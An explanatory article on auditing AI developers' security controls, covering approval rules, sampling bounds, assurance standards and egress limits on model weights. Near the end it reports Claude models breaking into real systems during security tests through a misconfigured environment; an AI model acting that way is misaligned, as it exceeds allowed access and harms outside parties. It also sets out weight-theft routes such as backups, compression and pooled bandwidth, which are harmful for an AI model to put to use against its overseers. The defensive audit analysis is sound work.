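# Limited-scope security audits of AI developers: what they can and cannot establish

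## What a limited-scope security audit of an AI developer is

A limited-scope security audit of an AI developer is an independent examination of an agreed subset of the developer's security measures, with no conclusion on the rest. Suppose a company that trains large AI models keeps their weights on its own servers. The weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company. The company therefore requires a second person's approval before anyone opens those files. An outside firm obtains the record of every access in the last quarter, checks whether each one had that approval, and reports what it found. The firm does not examine the data-centre doors, the staff laptops, the hiring checks or the software suppliers.

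A full-scope audit of the same company would examine every measure that a stated standard requires within a stated boundary, probably including those that secure doors and laptops.

### What the developer protects, and from whom

Weights get most of the attention because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to generate about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run them and avoids the developer's usage limits and monitoring. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes it somewhat easier to notice or block an attempt to copy them out.

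*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, covers a second asset, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such an insight can be a few sentences long. Someone can memorize it or reveal it in a conference talk, and an approval rule on weight files won't prevent that. However, a thief needs their own chips, data and engineers to profit from an insight, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately.

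The third thing to protect is integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with the training or the internal systems around the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts sabotage alongside theft as a failure of information security. A saboteur can alter training data without copying anything, so controls against copying may not stop him. Both RAND reports concentrate on theft and largely leave sabotage aside, so a RAND security level does not measure security in general.

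As for the thieves, RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind a single operation and defines one security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should hold off | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making a moderate effort | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
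| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | A hundred people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

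To decide which protective measures belong in each level, RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 methods of attack, and estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. The team started with the rule that a measure belongs in the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks.

SL1 to SL4 describe systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers. SL5 is worded more weakly, as a system for which someone could plausibly make that claim, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed fundamentally about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are still used despite this disagreement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier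 laboratories and government partners, writes the top level as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.

The approval rule, which RAND calls multiparty authorisation, belongs to SL3, the first level where the attackers include the developer's own staff. It is one of about forty items that SL3 adds to everything in SL1 and SL2, so an auditor who finds every approval in order has learned very little about whether the developer is at SL3. Checking all forty items would not settle the question either. RAND says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and an entry such as "effective honeypots" (decoys that lure intruders) would need much more precise wording before two auditors could agree on a pass.

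### The terms an auditor needs

A *control* is a technical or procedural measure meant to prevent, detect or contain a security failure. The approval rule is a control whether software enforces it or it is only written in a memo, though the written rule is easier to ignore.

A *key control* is one whose failure would by itself leave an important risk largely unaddressed. Whether the approval rule is key depends on what other controls protect the weights. If any engineer with a password could otherwise copy the weights to a drive, the rule is key, because without it one bribed employee could steal them. If engineers can reach the weights only through an interface that never releases the full file, losing the rule would increase the risk less. RAND's SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, and the better a developer meets that requirement, the fewer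 key controls it ought to have. Identifying key controls takes judgement. RAND's experts agreed more readily about which measures belonged on the lists than about which ones contributed most to security.

The *scope boundary* is the line between the systems, sites, people and suppliers that an audit covers and those it leaves out. A scope of "every access to model weights" still leaves a lot open. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Servers that answer customers have to load the weights routinely, without a human approving each load. A sensible audit would probably exclude those loads, and it should state the exclusion. A forgotten backup is a worse problem because, as RAND warns, extra copies with weaker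 protection can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Such a backup is a *bypass*, a route to the protected asset that does not pass through the control.

*Design effectiveness* is whether a control would meet its aim if people carried it out as described. A rule requiring a second signature for each access to the weights could fail if it lets the requester choose the approver, because an engineer could pick a junior colleague who reports to her. It could also fail if the system accepts an approval that arrives the day after the access. In either case, one determined insider could still get to the weights even if every access had its second signature.

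*Operating effectiveness* is whether people or software carried out the control as described throughout a period, such as whether all forty requests got approval. The firm in the example tests only this. If nobody has examined the control's design, the control may pass every test even though the rule behind it is bad.

### What separates an audit from its neighbours

Brundage and colleagues reserve the word *audit* for a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The level of confidence in the auditor's conclusion is separate from how much the auditor examined.

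In a penetration test, the testers act as attackers, looking for unexpected weaknesses and chaining them. In the example, they would try to get the weights without approval, and they might well succeed even in a quarter when every recorded access was properly approved.

A certification is an outside body's formal statement, based on an audit, that an organisation meets a published standard. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers already obtain the common commercial security attestations, ISO and SOC 2.

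A model evaluation tests what a model can or will do, such as whether it helps a user plan a cyberattack. It does not show whether somebody can steal the model. Gomez and colleagues make the related point that safeguards that work on the model itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, do not protect the weights from theft.

A company's internal reviewers can see more than most outsiders can, but they answer to the company. Formal internal auditors report to the board instead of the managers whose work they check, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

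*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance, whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy, whether the framework and its implementation would control the risk. Developers that have promised outside review have tended to promise only part of what these two questions cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published commitments. Anthropic's framework at the time offered a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI required outside validation of its security controls but did not commit to an audit of whether it followed its framework as a whole.

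### Why anyone would ask for less than everything

The obvious reasons to limit an audit's scope are money and time. Reviewers' fees generally rise with the hours they spend, Homewood and colleagues note, and the company also needs staff time for interviews, attention from managers, and lawyers to oversee which documents go out. A review takes longer when the relevant information is scattered across several teams. Checking one approval record avoids much of this expense and delay. But some costs stay the same whatever the scope, so a small developer may find even a narrow audit expensive.

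Speed matters more in auditing AI developers than in most industries. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. A firm that tests only one control can hope to finish before the company rebuilds it, and to repeat the test the next quarter.

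A limited audit of this sort can draw on existing IT and security auditors. Specialists who can judge a frontier model's dangerous capabilities are scarce, according to Gomez and colleagues, but ordinary IT and security audit skills carry over well to the access controls, logging and monitoring around the model. The firm in the example needs somebody who understands where the weights are stored and how the company grants access to them, not a machine-learning research team.

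A security team's strongest reason to limit an audit's scope may be the risk of exposing the developer's defences. A reviewer who learns how a developer defends itself becomes a target, and so do the reviewer's files. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Their remedies include sharing less, tracking which files reviewers open, and splitting duties among reviewers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, similarly recommends least privilege (no more access than the task requires) and data minimisation for outsiders who test models. An audit of one approval rule fits these principles because the company hands over only one set of records and the means to check it.

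A buyer who wants a cheap audit can get one that is narrow or one that is shallow. The "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe covers a company's whole safety framework but relies on structural information, such as organisation charts and public documents, so it might not reveal that nobody follows the approval rule. The approval audit checks individual requests against that one rule and would not reveal that the company has no others.

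A customer, an insurer or a regulator may want a limited-scope audit because they care about one promise in particular, and a report on the whole security programme might bury the answer. A less respectable reason for limiting the scope is that a developer who picks the controls can pick the ones it expects to pass. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments that use their non-public information.

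They also warn that a narrow audit invites an abstraction error, their term for treating a partial unit of analysis as enough to judge the whole organisation. To avoid this, they propose examining companies' practices as a whole, though they accept that an individual audit may concentrate on one area if other audits cover the rest. Outsiders such as customers and regulators will often have only one audit, for example a report that every recorded access to the model weights last quarter had its second approval, and must work out what they can conclude from it.

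## How the audit is carried out and what a clean test result proves

The conclusions outsiders can draw from a report of approved accesses depend on how the auditor produced it. Suppose that staff at a busier developer than the one with forty requests opened model weight files 600 times between April and June, and the developer wants an outside firm to report on whether a second person approved each access. The auditor agrees with the developer on what counts as a pass, follows one request from start to finish, obtains a list of all the others, checks some or all of them and writes up her findings. A mistake in an early step can undermine the later ones. If the list omits accesses made at night, for example, the audit cannot show whether those were approved, even if every daytime access was.

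### Agreeing on the test

The claim "access to the weights is properly controlled" is too vague to check, so the auditor needs criteria, meaning conditions that each access either meets or fails. For this claim, the criteria might be that someone on the list of approvers, other than the requester, approved the access in the approval system before it began.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards that accountants follow in this kind of work. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance on anything other than past financial information, lists five qualities of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to reasonably consistent results. Complete criteria omit nothing that could reasonably affect a reader's decision, which is harder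 to achieve in security. For example, if the criteria above did not mention time, an approval given the day after the access would pass.

The two sides then write down the tests. IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) covers agreed-upon procedures engagements, in which the auditor performs listed tests and reports the findings without giving an opinion. Under its guidance, "compare", "trace" and "recalculate" are usually clear enough, but "evaluate" and "test" are too vague unless the auditor also states what she did and how much of it. One of its examples of a bad procedure is a review of cost allocations to see whether they are reasonable. A review of access to model weights "for appropriateness" would be bad for the same reason, but "compare the start time of each access with the time of its approval" would be acceptable.

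The auditor and the developer also need to define the period and scope carefully. "April to June" leaves it unclear how to treat an access on 2 April that was approved on 31 March, so they might agree to count each access by the time it began. They also name the storage systems and user accounts in scope, and state that they exclude automatic loads by the servers that answer customers.

A developer could use these negotiations to steer the auditor towards its best-run systems. Under ISRS 4400, an accountant who knows that the tests do not suit the purpose of the engagement has to refuse the job. One warning sign the IAASB gives is that somebody chose the tests to bias the readers' decisions. Its assurance standard suggests asking who selected the criteria, and whether the organisation is leaving out more significant activities with worse results. An AI developer might offer an audit of approvals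 for last year's model while its newest weights are on a research cluster where nobody needs approval. The safeguards would work in that case only if the accountant found out about the cluster.

### Following one request

Before looking at hundreds of records, the auditor usually picks one request and walks through it, from the engineer's application and the approver's decision to the temporary credential that opens the files and the log entry that records the access. At each step she compares what happened with the developer's written description. The walkthrough shows her what records the control produces, and it can also reveal a design flaw, such as a form that lets the requester choose the approver. Because it covers a single case, it shows only that the control can work.

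The assessor can gather evidence in three ways, which the US standards agency NIST describes in SP 800-53A Revision 5 (Pillitteri, 2022), the companion to its catalogue of security controls. She can *examine* something, such as the approval policy, a log or an approval as it happens. She can *interview* people. Or she can *test* a mechanism by operating it under set conditions and comparing its behaviour with what it should do.

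Auditors often use "test" more loosely than NIST does. NIST would call reading sixty approval records an examination. A test would be to request the weights without an approval and see whether the system blocks the request. Interviews alone are weak evidence that a control works, because people describe what they believe happens or what they think should happen. However, interviews can reveal things the auditor might never find in the approval records, such as a team's use of a shared administrator account when things are urgent.

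NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a guide written for earlier revisions of SP 800-53A, grades an assessment by its depth and coverage. Depth is how rigorously the assessor examines the material, and coverage is how much of it she examines. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. At basic depth, she checks the approval policy for required content and obvious errors, and watches an approval take place. Focused depth adds closer reading and active investigation, perhaps of how the approval software is configured. At comprehensive depth, she analyses the material thoroughly enough to have significant grounds for confidence in it.

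Basic coverage means checking a representative sample. Focused coverage adds specific cases that matter for the purpose, such as every access by an administrator, and comprehensive coverage adds still more. The overview doesn't give numbers for these grades, so an auditor who claims comprehensive coverage still needs to tell readers how many requests she checked. An assessor can also examine a few cases in great depth, as in a walkthrough, which gives little coverage.

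The overview describes another problem that matters more in a narrow audit than in a broad one. Some controls have precursors, meaning other controls the assessor should look at first because she needs the results. The approval rule depends on the login system, since an approval by "M. Ortiz" is worthless if the requester can log in as M. Ortiz. If the login system is outside the agreed scope, the auditor has to rely on it without checking it, and she should state this in her report.

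### Getting a complete list

The auditor next obtains the population, which in this case is every access to the weights between April and June. She should start from a record of accesses, such as the storage system's own log of who read which file, and look for an approval to match each one. The approval system is the most convenient source, but it contains only the requests that people submitted, so an engineer who opened the weights without asking would not appear in it. If she starts with the approvals and looks for matching accesses, she can get a perfect result at a company where half the staff ignore the rule.

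She also needs reason to think the access log is complete. She can run the query herself instead of accepting a spreadsheet, look for gaps in the numbering of entries, and compare the total with a second source, such as the system that issues the temporary credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes a similar check in its guidelines for auditors of companies that train models, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). To test whether a developer followed its secure development process, the auditor obtains an inventory of all models the developer built or changed during the period and compares it with training-job logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines before drawing a sample. A developer could easily leave an experimental model off the inventory, but the computing jobs that trained it would probably still be in the logs.

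An auditor can follow the accounting standards without checking that the records are complete. The IAASB illustrates agreed-upon procedures with a report on purchasing. The accountant gets a list of a year's contracts from management, finds 125 on it, picks out the 37 worth more than $25,000, and reports that all 37 went through bidding by at least three approved contractors. None of the three procedures tests whether the list is complete. If a manager had left an embarrassing contract off it, the accountant would still have reported 37 out of 37. She states where the list came from, so the report isn't misleading, but a reader who skips that line could easily believe she had looked at every large contract. Readers who want completeness checked have to get that check into the agreed procedures. Even then, comparing records can't reveal accesses that no system recorded, so the check is limited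 by the quality of the developer's records.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor is satisfied with the list of 600 accesses and checks 60 chosen at random. All 60 have a valid approval. How many of the other 540 might lack one?

Let *p* be the share of accesses that lack a valid approval. If the auditor checks *n* accesses chosen at random, and the list is much longer than the sample, they all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a company breaks its own rule in 5% of accesses, a sample of 25 comes out clean about 28% of the time. With a sample of 60, the chance falls to 4.6%.

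The auditor doesn't know *p*, so she works backwards. She looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when a sample has no exceptions. It is about 3/*n*, which is easier to work out in one's head.

| Random accesses checked, all clean | Chance of this result if 1% lack approval | Chance of this result if 5% lack approval | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
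|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 25.9% |
| 25 | 78% | 28% | 11.3% |
| 60 | 55% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 4.9% | under 0.1% | 1.0% |

The bound means that if the true failure rate were higher than 4.9%, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would come out clean. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could well be zero. It also doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 4.9%. To claim that, the auditor would have to account for what she believed about the developer before she started.

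For a list of only 600, she can do the calculation exactly, and the answer is slightly better. A random sample of 60 would miss every unapproved access just under 5% of the time if there were 28 of them, and slightly more than 5% of the time if there were 27. So by the usual 5% standard, a perfect result in 60 cases is compatible with as many as 27 unapproved accesses in a single quarter, which is a lot for a control that is supposed to stop a bribed employee.

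The formula applies only if the 60 cases are selected at random, not if the developer chooses them or the auditor takes the first 60 on the list. A subtler mistake is to pick three days at random and check every access on those days. Failures tend to cluster, for instance when the approval service is down for an afternoon and people work around it, so the auditor may learn little more from 60 accesses over three days than from three separate cases. If she draws the 60 at random from the whole quarter, the calculation remains valid even when failures cluster.

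She may also want to add some cases deliberately, as NIST's focused coverage suggests, such as accesses at three in the morning or by people who resigned soon afterwards. These may well be more revealing than the random cases, but she can't count them towards *n*.

### When a case fails

An exception is a tested case in which the control did not work as described. If one of the 60 accesses has no approval, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 4.9% to about 7.7%. One failure in 60 also suggests about ten in the full list, so it makes sense to check the other 540. The exception proves that the control failed at least once, even if every other result is clean, but it does not prove that anybody stole anything.

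The number of exceptions can be a poor guide to how serious they are. In a second version of IAASB's example purchasing report, the accountant finds that one of the 37 contracts, worth $65,000, was awarded without bidding, which management says was due to an emergency. She also finds that the final payment differed from the contract price in 26 of the 37 contracts, which management attributes to a 1% increase in the sales tax rate. The missing bid may be more serious than the 26 mismatches, which are probably harmless.

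Access logs can contain harmless exceptions, much like payments that differ from the contract by the amount of a tax rise. If two servers' clocks disagree by a few seconds, dozens of approvals may seem to arrive just after the access they allowed. A single access with no approval would matter far more, but a summary that only counted exceptions would not show the difference. The parties can agree in advance on a tolerance for clock differences, such as one minute, just as the first purchasing report ignores differences of up to $100. A tolerance that the developer proposes after seeing the results deserves more suspicion.

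The accountant in the illustration records the emergency as management's explanation and does not judge whether it excuses the missing bid. Likewise, if the developer says that an engineer had to fix an outage at night, the auditor of the approval rule should record that as the developer's explanation and let readers decide how much the exception matters.

### When one access matters more than the rate

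In much of accounting, the failure rate is roughly what the reader needs. If 2% of expense claims are wrong, the loss is probably small and the company can recover some of it. The harm from stolen model weights is not proportional to the failure rate, because a thief needs only one copy and the developer cannot get it back.

Suppose that exactly one of the 600 accesses lacked approval, and that somebody copied the files during that access. The failure rate would be below 0.2%, which would look excellent in most audits, but a random sample of 60 would have a 90% chance of missing that access. The auditor would need to check 570 of the 600 to have a 95% chance of including it.

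For a control like this one, it is usually better to test every logged case than a sample. A short program can match each entry in the access log to an approval and flag any access where the approval is missing, late or from the requester. Checking 60,000 entries this way takes little more effort than checking 600. There is no sampling error, so if the program flags nothing, the auditor can report that every recorded access met the criteria.

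The auditor can run the program on the developer's machines and take away only the totals and the exceptions, so that she sees no more of the developer's records than necessary. She still needs to check the program, perhaps by adding a few fake records that lack approvals to a copy of the data and seeing whether it flags them.

Sampling remains useful for questions that a program can't answer, such as whether approvers understood what they were approving. An approver who accepts forty requests in two minutes meets the criteria each time but probably hasn't read any of the requests. To find this out, someone has to read the requests and talk to the people involved, and sixty may be a sensible number for that. A good audit of the approval rule would probably match all 600 records by program and read a sample closely.

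Even if every logged access matches a request, the check covers only accesses made through systems that keep logs. Someone planning to steal the weights has a strong reason to look for a way around those systems instead of filing a request.

### Why one test can be enough for software

So far the approvals could have come from people who sometimes forget. Suppose instead that software holds the decryption key for the weights and releases it only after two different people have approved the request. A person may sometimes skip the rule, but the same program with the same settings will treat every request alike. Checking sixty examples therefore adds little to checking one. Auditors sometimes call checking a single example a test of one.

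An auditor who reads only approved requests never sees what the software does with an unapproved one, which is what the control is for. She should ask for the weights without an approval and confirm that the software refuses. She should then try the other cases that the program might handle differently, such as a request that its own author has approved or an approval that has expired, so "one test" means one test for each kind of case. It is best to do this on the live system, because a test copy may have different settings. Gomez and colleagues likewise think the main advantage of auditing the systems around a model is learning whether controls work in live operation.

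A test in June shows how the software behaved in June. To reach a conclusion about the whole quarter, the auditor also needs evidence that nobody changed the software or its settings after 1 April, and that no administrator switched it off for an afternoon. The change history may provide this evidence if administrators can't edit it. If the developer replaced the software in May, the auditor has two controls to test.

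### Three kinds of report

The auditor can do the same work under different professional standards, which determine what she may claim at the end. The term *limited assurance* is confusing because it describes the auditor's level of confidence, not the audit's scope.

| Kind of engagement | Who decides on the tests | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | The auditor and the client agree on them | Findings only, with no opinion |
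| Limited assurance | The auditor | Whether anything she saw makes her believe that the criteria were not met |
| Reasonable assurance | The auditor | Her opinion on whether the criteria were met |

In agreed-upon procedures, the client acknowledges that the tests suit its purpose, and the auditor takes no position on whether they do. She must state that further tests might have revealed other matters. The IAASB does not count this work as an audit, although most people would call it one. Readers also have reason to check whether the auditor was independent, because the international ethics code for accountants does not require independence for agreed-upon procedures. An accountant working under ISRS 4400 must therefore state in her report whether any independence requirement applied to her.

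The American equivalent is AT-C section 215, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Practitioners who follow it also report findings without giving an opinion, but the American rules generally require them to be independent of the organisation they examine.

In an assurance engagement, the auditor decides what to test and takes responsibility for having done enough. If she finds something unexpected, she may have to do more testing than she planned, whereas under agreed-upon procedures she would need the client's agreement to change the procedures. For reasonable assurance, she reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and can then write that in her opinion the control operated effectively. The IAASB says reasonable assurance is less than certainty, partly because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than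 conclusive.

For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk of being wrong. She may rely more on interviews and on comparing totals, check fewer cases, and do little or no testing of controls. She words her conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a failure. She must tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance engagement. The IAASB allows a wide range, from work that raises readers' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential to work that falls just short of reasonable assurance.

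The IAASB also notes that auditors can't ordinarily put a number on the level of assurance, so the 95% in the sampling formula doesn't measure it. An auditor could correctly calculate a 95% bound from a list she had no good reason to trust, but she shouldn't offer reasonable assurance on the result. She also may not switch to limited assurance because she failed to get the evidence for reasonable assurance. If the developer can't produce its April logs, for example, she has to qualify her conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the engagement.

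A narrow audit can provide a higher level of assurance than a broad one. Suppose one auditor matches all 600 accesses to their approvals, tries to bypass the approval software and checks its change history. She could offer reasonable assurance on that single control. A second auditor interviews the head of each security team, reads the policies on everything from doors to suppliers, and reports that nothing has come to her attention to suggest a problem. She has covered far more of the company but offers only limited assurance.

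An auditor can also combine the two in one report, because the IAASB allows separate conclusions at different levels of assurance. It also allows an engagement to cover one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect. This suits AI security, where some measures, such as RAND's honeypots, still lack criteria as precise as those for the approval rule. A report on one aspect may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject.

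Few accountants know how a developer stores its weights, so either kind of engagement may require an outside security engineer. The accountant remains responsible for the findings or the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has since made narrow amendments to the rules in both standards on using outside experts. A security consultancy without accountants might follow neither standard, and readers of its report would then have to judge the work from the consultancy's own description.

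### What the auditor can write

After checking the random sample, and with the criteria set out alongside, the auditor could write:

> We selected 60 requests at random from the 600 recorded accesses to model weights, April to June. We found no exceptions.

The evidence supports this statement. A reader can work out the upper bound from the sample size, and can tell from the word "recorded" that the auditor started from a log. Another auditor with the same records could repeat the work. ISRS 4400 discourages phrases such as "we certify" and "we verify" in such reports because they suggest an assurance the auditor has not given.

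A developer's marketing department may want something shorter. If the auditor adds a summary of her findings, ISRS 4400 requires her to state that it is no substitute for the full report, but many customers will see only the sentence on the developer's website. That sentence should not be:

> The weights are secure.

An engineer could have copied the weights from an old backup in May without filing a request, and all 60 sampled requests would still have passed.

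## Which controls can usefully be tested on their own

The audit misses the old backup because the approval rule covers one route to the weights and the engineer used another. Some controls are harder to avoid. Suppose the data centre that holds the weights has a single outside connection, and a device on it limits how fast data can leave. Anyone stealing the weights over the network has to send them through that device, whether they started with a backup, a stolen password or a bribed engineer.

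A *choke point* is a control that every route to stealing a model's weights has to pass through. If it works, it helps against every thief, including those whose methods nobody thought of. Other controls guard only one of several routes, so passing a test of one is evidence about that route alone. An auditor with time for only a few controls therefore needs to know how a thief could reach the weights and get them out before she can say which controls are worth testing on their own.

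### Anthropic's attack vectors and controls

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about its defences to try this out. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, released in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, lists six attack vectors: compromise of employees' devices, attacks through suppliers, physical attacks, compromise of cloud-hosted systems, privilege escalation (turning limited access into wider access) and exfiltration (getting the data out).

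Anthropic treats the first four of these six as ways to gain entry, privilege escalation as the middle of an attack and exfiltration as the end. An attacker needs only one of the four entry routes but always has to exfiltrate the weights. Someone who has infected an engineer's laptop, for example, still has to reach the weights and then move a very large file.

The same report describes four controls in some detail, out of more than 100 that Anthropic had added.

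| Control | What it does | Where it affects an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights | The way out, over the network |
| Two-party control | Makes an employee who wants the weights use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for a limited time | The middle, for anyone who has to ask for access |
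| Binary allowlisting | Lets employees' devices run only approved software | One way in, through devices |
| Change management | Requires extra reviews, cryptographic signatures and named owners for changes to sensitive code | One way in, through suppliers and code |

Binary allowlisting is probably the easiest of the four to test. The auditor could try to run a harmless unapproved program on a random selection of laptops and get a clear answer within a day. But a clean result would be only weak evidence that the weights are secure, because an attacker could still get in through a badly configured cloud server. Anthropic claims only that the measure, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware" on its devices.

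Two-party control covers more attacks because it applies at a later stage. A thief who has hijacked an engineer's account still needs a colleague's approval, whether he got the password from a laptop, a supplier or a break-in at the office. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed a version in which nobody has standing access to critical systems and people ask a colleague for temporary access. The company added that this design depends on a range of other security practices to work correctly.

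The control also works only against people who have to request access. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attacker who has already taken over a customer-facing server and can read the unencrypted weights there. This attacker doesn't need to request access, so the developer would have to stop him from sending the weights out.

Change management matters more than its place in the table suggests, because the egress limit and the approval system are software. Someone who can change that software without review can raise the limit or approve their own request. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, which hold some of its research code and most of the important code for developing models and running infrastructure. An auditor would want to know whether those codebases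 include the code for the egress limit.

The published list has changed since 2025. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) keeps the six vectors but names ten notable controls. Egress limits, two-party control and binary allowlisting remain from the earlier list. The other seven are hardware login keys, approved devices, limits on where cloud systems may store weights, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, separation between networks, central monitoring, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Change management is not among the ten, although the April document shows Anthropic still practised it.

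According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's second risk report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one of the caveats concerns the egress limit, where it could matter a great deal, or the laptops.

### An egress limit as a choke point

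Anthropic describes its weights only as "multi-terabyte", so this example assumes a 2-terabyte model, which is 16 trillion bits. Copying the whole file over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. If the developer limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 18.5 days.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is still a preliminary draft, would keep the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. The limit is intended to prevent theft of the weights over the network even if other security measures fail. It is practical because the weights are much larger than the data that needs to leave, such as a page of text answering a customer.

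A limit on total volume is stronger than a limit on speed, which on its own only delays theft. At 10 megabits per second, an attacker would have the whole model on day 19. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than that, whatever the method. A strict cap may also cut off paying customers. Because text compresses far better than weights do, the paper suggests that a developer could compress its models' answers and set a tighter cap.

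How much the delay is worth depends on the chance of catching him in the meantime. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft on any day. If the transfer takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*.

If *p*, the daily chance of catching the thief, is 10%, a thief who needs 4.4 hours succeeds about 98% of the time, while one who needs 18.5 days succeeds about 14% of the time. Treating the daily chance as fixed is a simplification that probably overstates the benefit of slowing a thief down, because an alarm that is broken on the first day may well still be broken on the eighteenth.

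An attacker could also shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Brown and colleagues estimate that the weights could be compressed by a factor of 16 to 100, which would cut the transfer time from 18.5 days to between 4.4 and 28 hours. They experimented on fairly small open models, so the factor for a frontier model is uncertain. Still, a developer that based its limit on the full file size may have much less time than it thinks.

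For this reason, the auditor has to report how low the limit is. In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" and expected to reach limits that would make undetected theft very difficult only over time. The company could have passed an audit that checked only whether a limit existed, whether that limit was 10 megabits per second or 1 gigabit per second. The auditor could check the figure by sending a large harmless file out of the protected systems and timing the transfer.

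### What else has to hold

A slow connection protects the weights only if there is no faster one. Backup links, maintenance links and connections to a cloud provider all count, as do the connections at any second site that holds a copy. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic. If each of 100 servers may send 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls them all can send a gigabit per second, which brings the time needed to copy the weights back to 4.4 hours.

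Developers don't always know which connections they have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, during security tests, reached the internet and broke into real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. That environment did not store weights, but an auditor who relied on a diagram of it would have missed the open connection. Auditors should therefore look for unexpected ways out as well as test the known one. A good place to start would be the developer's list of exceptions to the egress limit, if it has one. In May 2025, Anthropic was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

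Under the draft SL5 standard, data transfers too large for the bandwidth limit travel on encrypted drives instead of over the network. This is sensible, but it creates another route to guard, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The auditor needs to find out who may write to such drives, who holds the decryption keys and what checks are made when a drive leaves the building.

The alarm on an egress limit also has to work. A quarter without alerts is poor evidence that it does, because a broken alarm produces no alerts either. Another of Anthropic's safeguards failed this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the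 logging of what they would have flagged. The auditor should therefore test the alarm by setting it off herself.

The developer also has to respond in time. If a compressed copy can leave in 28 hours and the alarm goes off in the first hour of a long weekend, the developer needs someone on duty who is authorized to cut the connection without waiting for a manager. The auditor can use a drill to measure how long it takes from the first suspicious traffic until someone blocks it. That time has to be shorter than the fastest plausible transfer, with some margin. The auditor also needs evidence that nobody can raise the limit without being noticed, which means testing change management for the software that enforces it.

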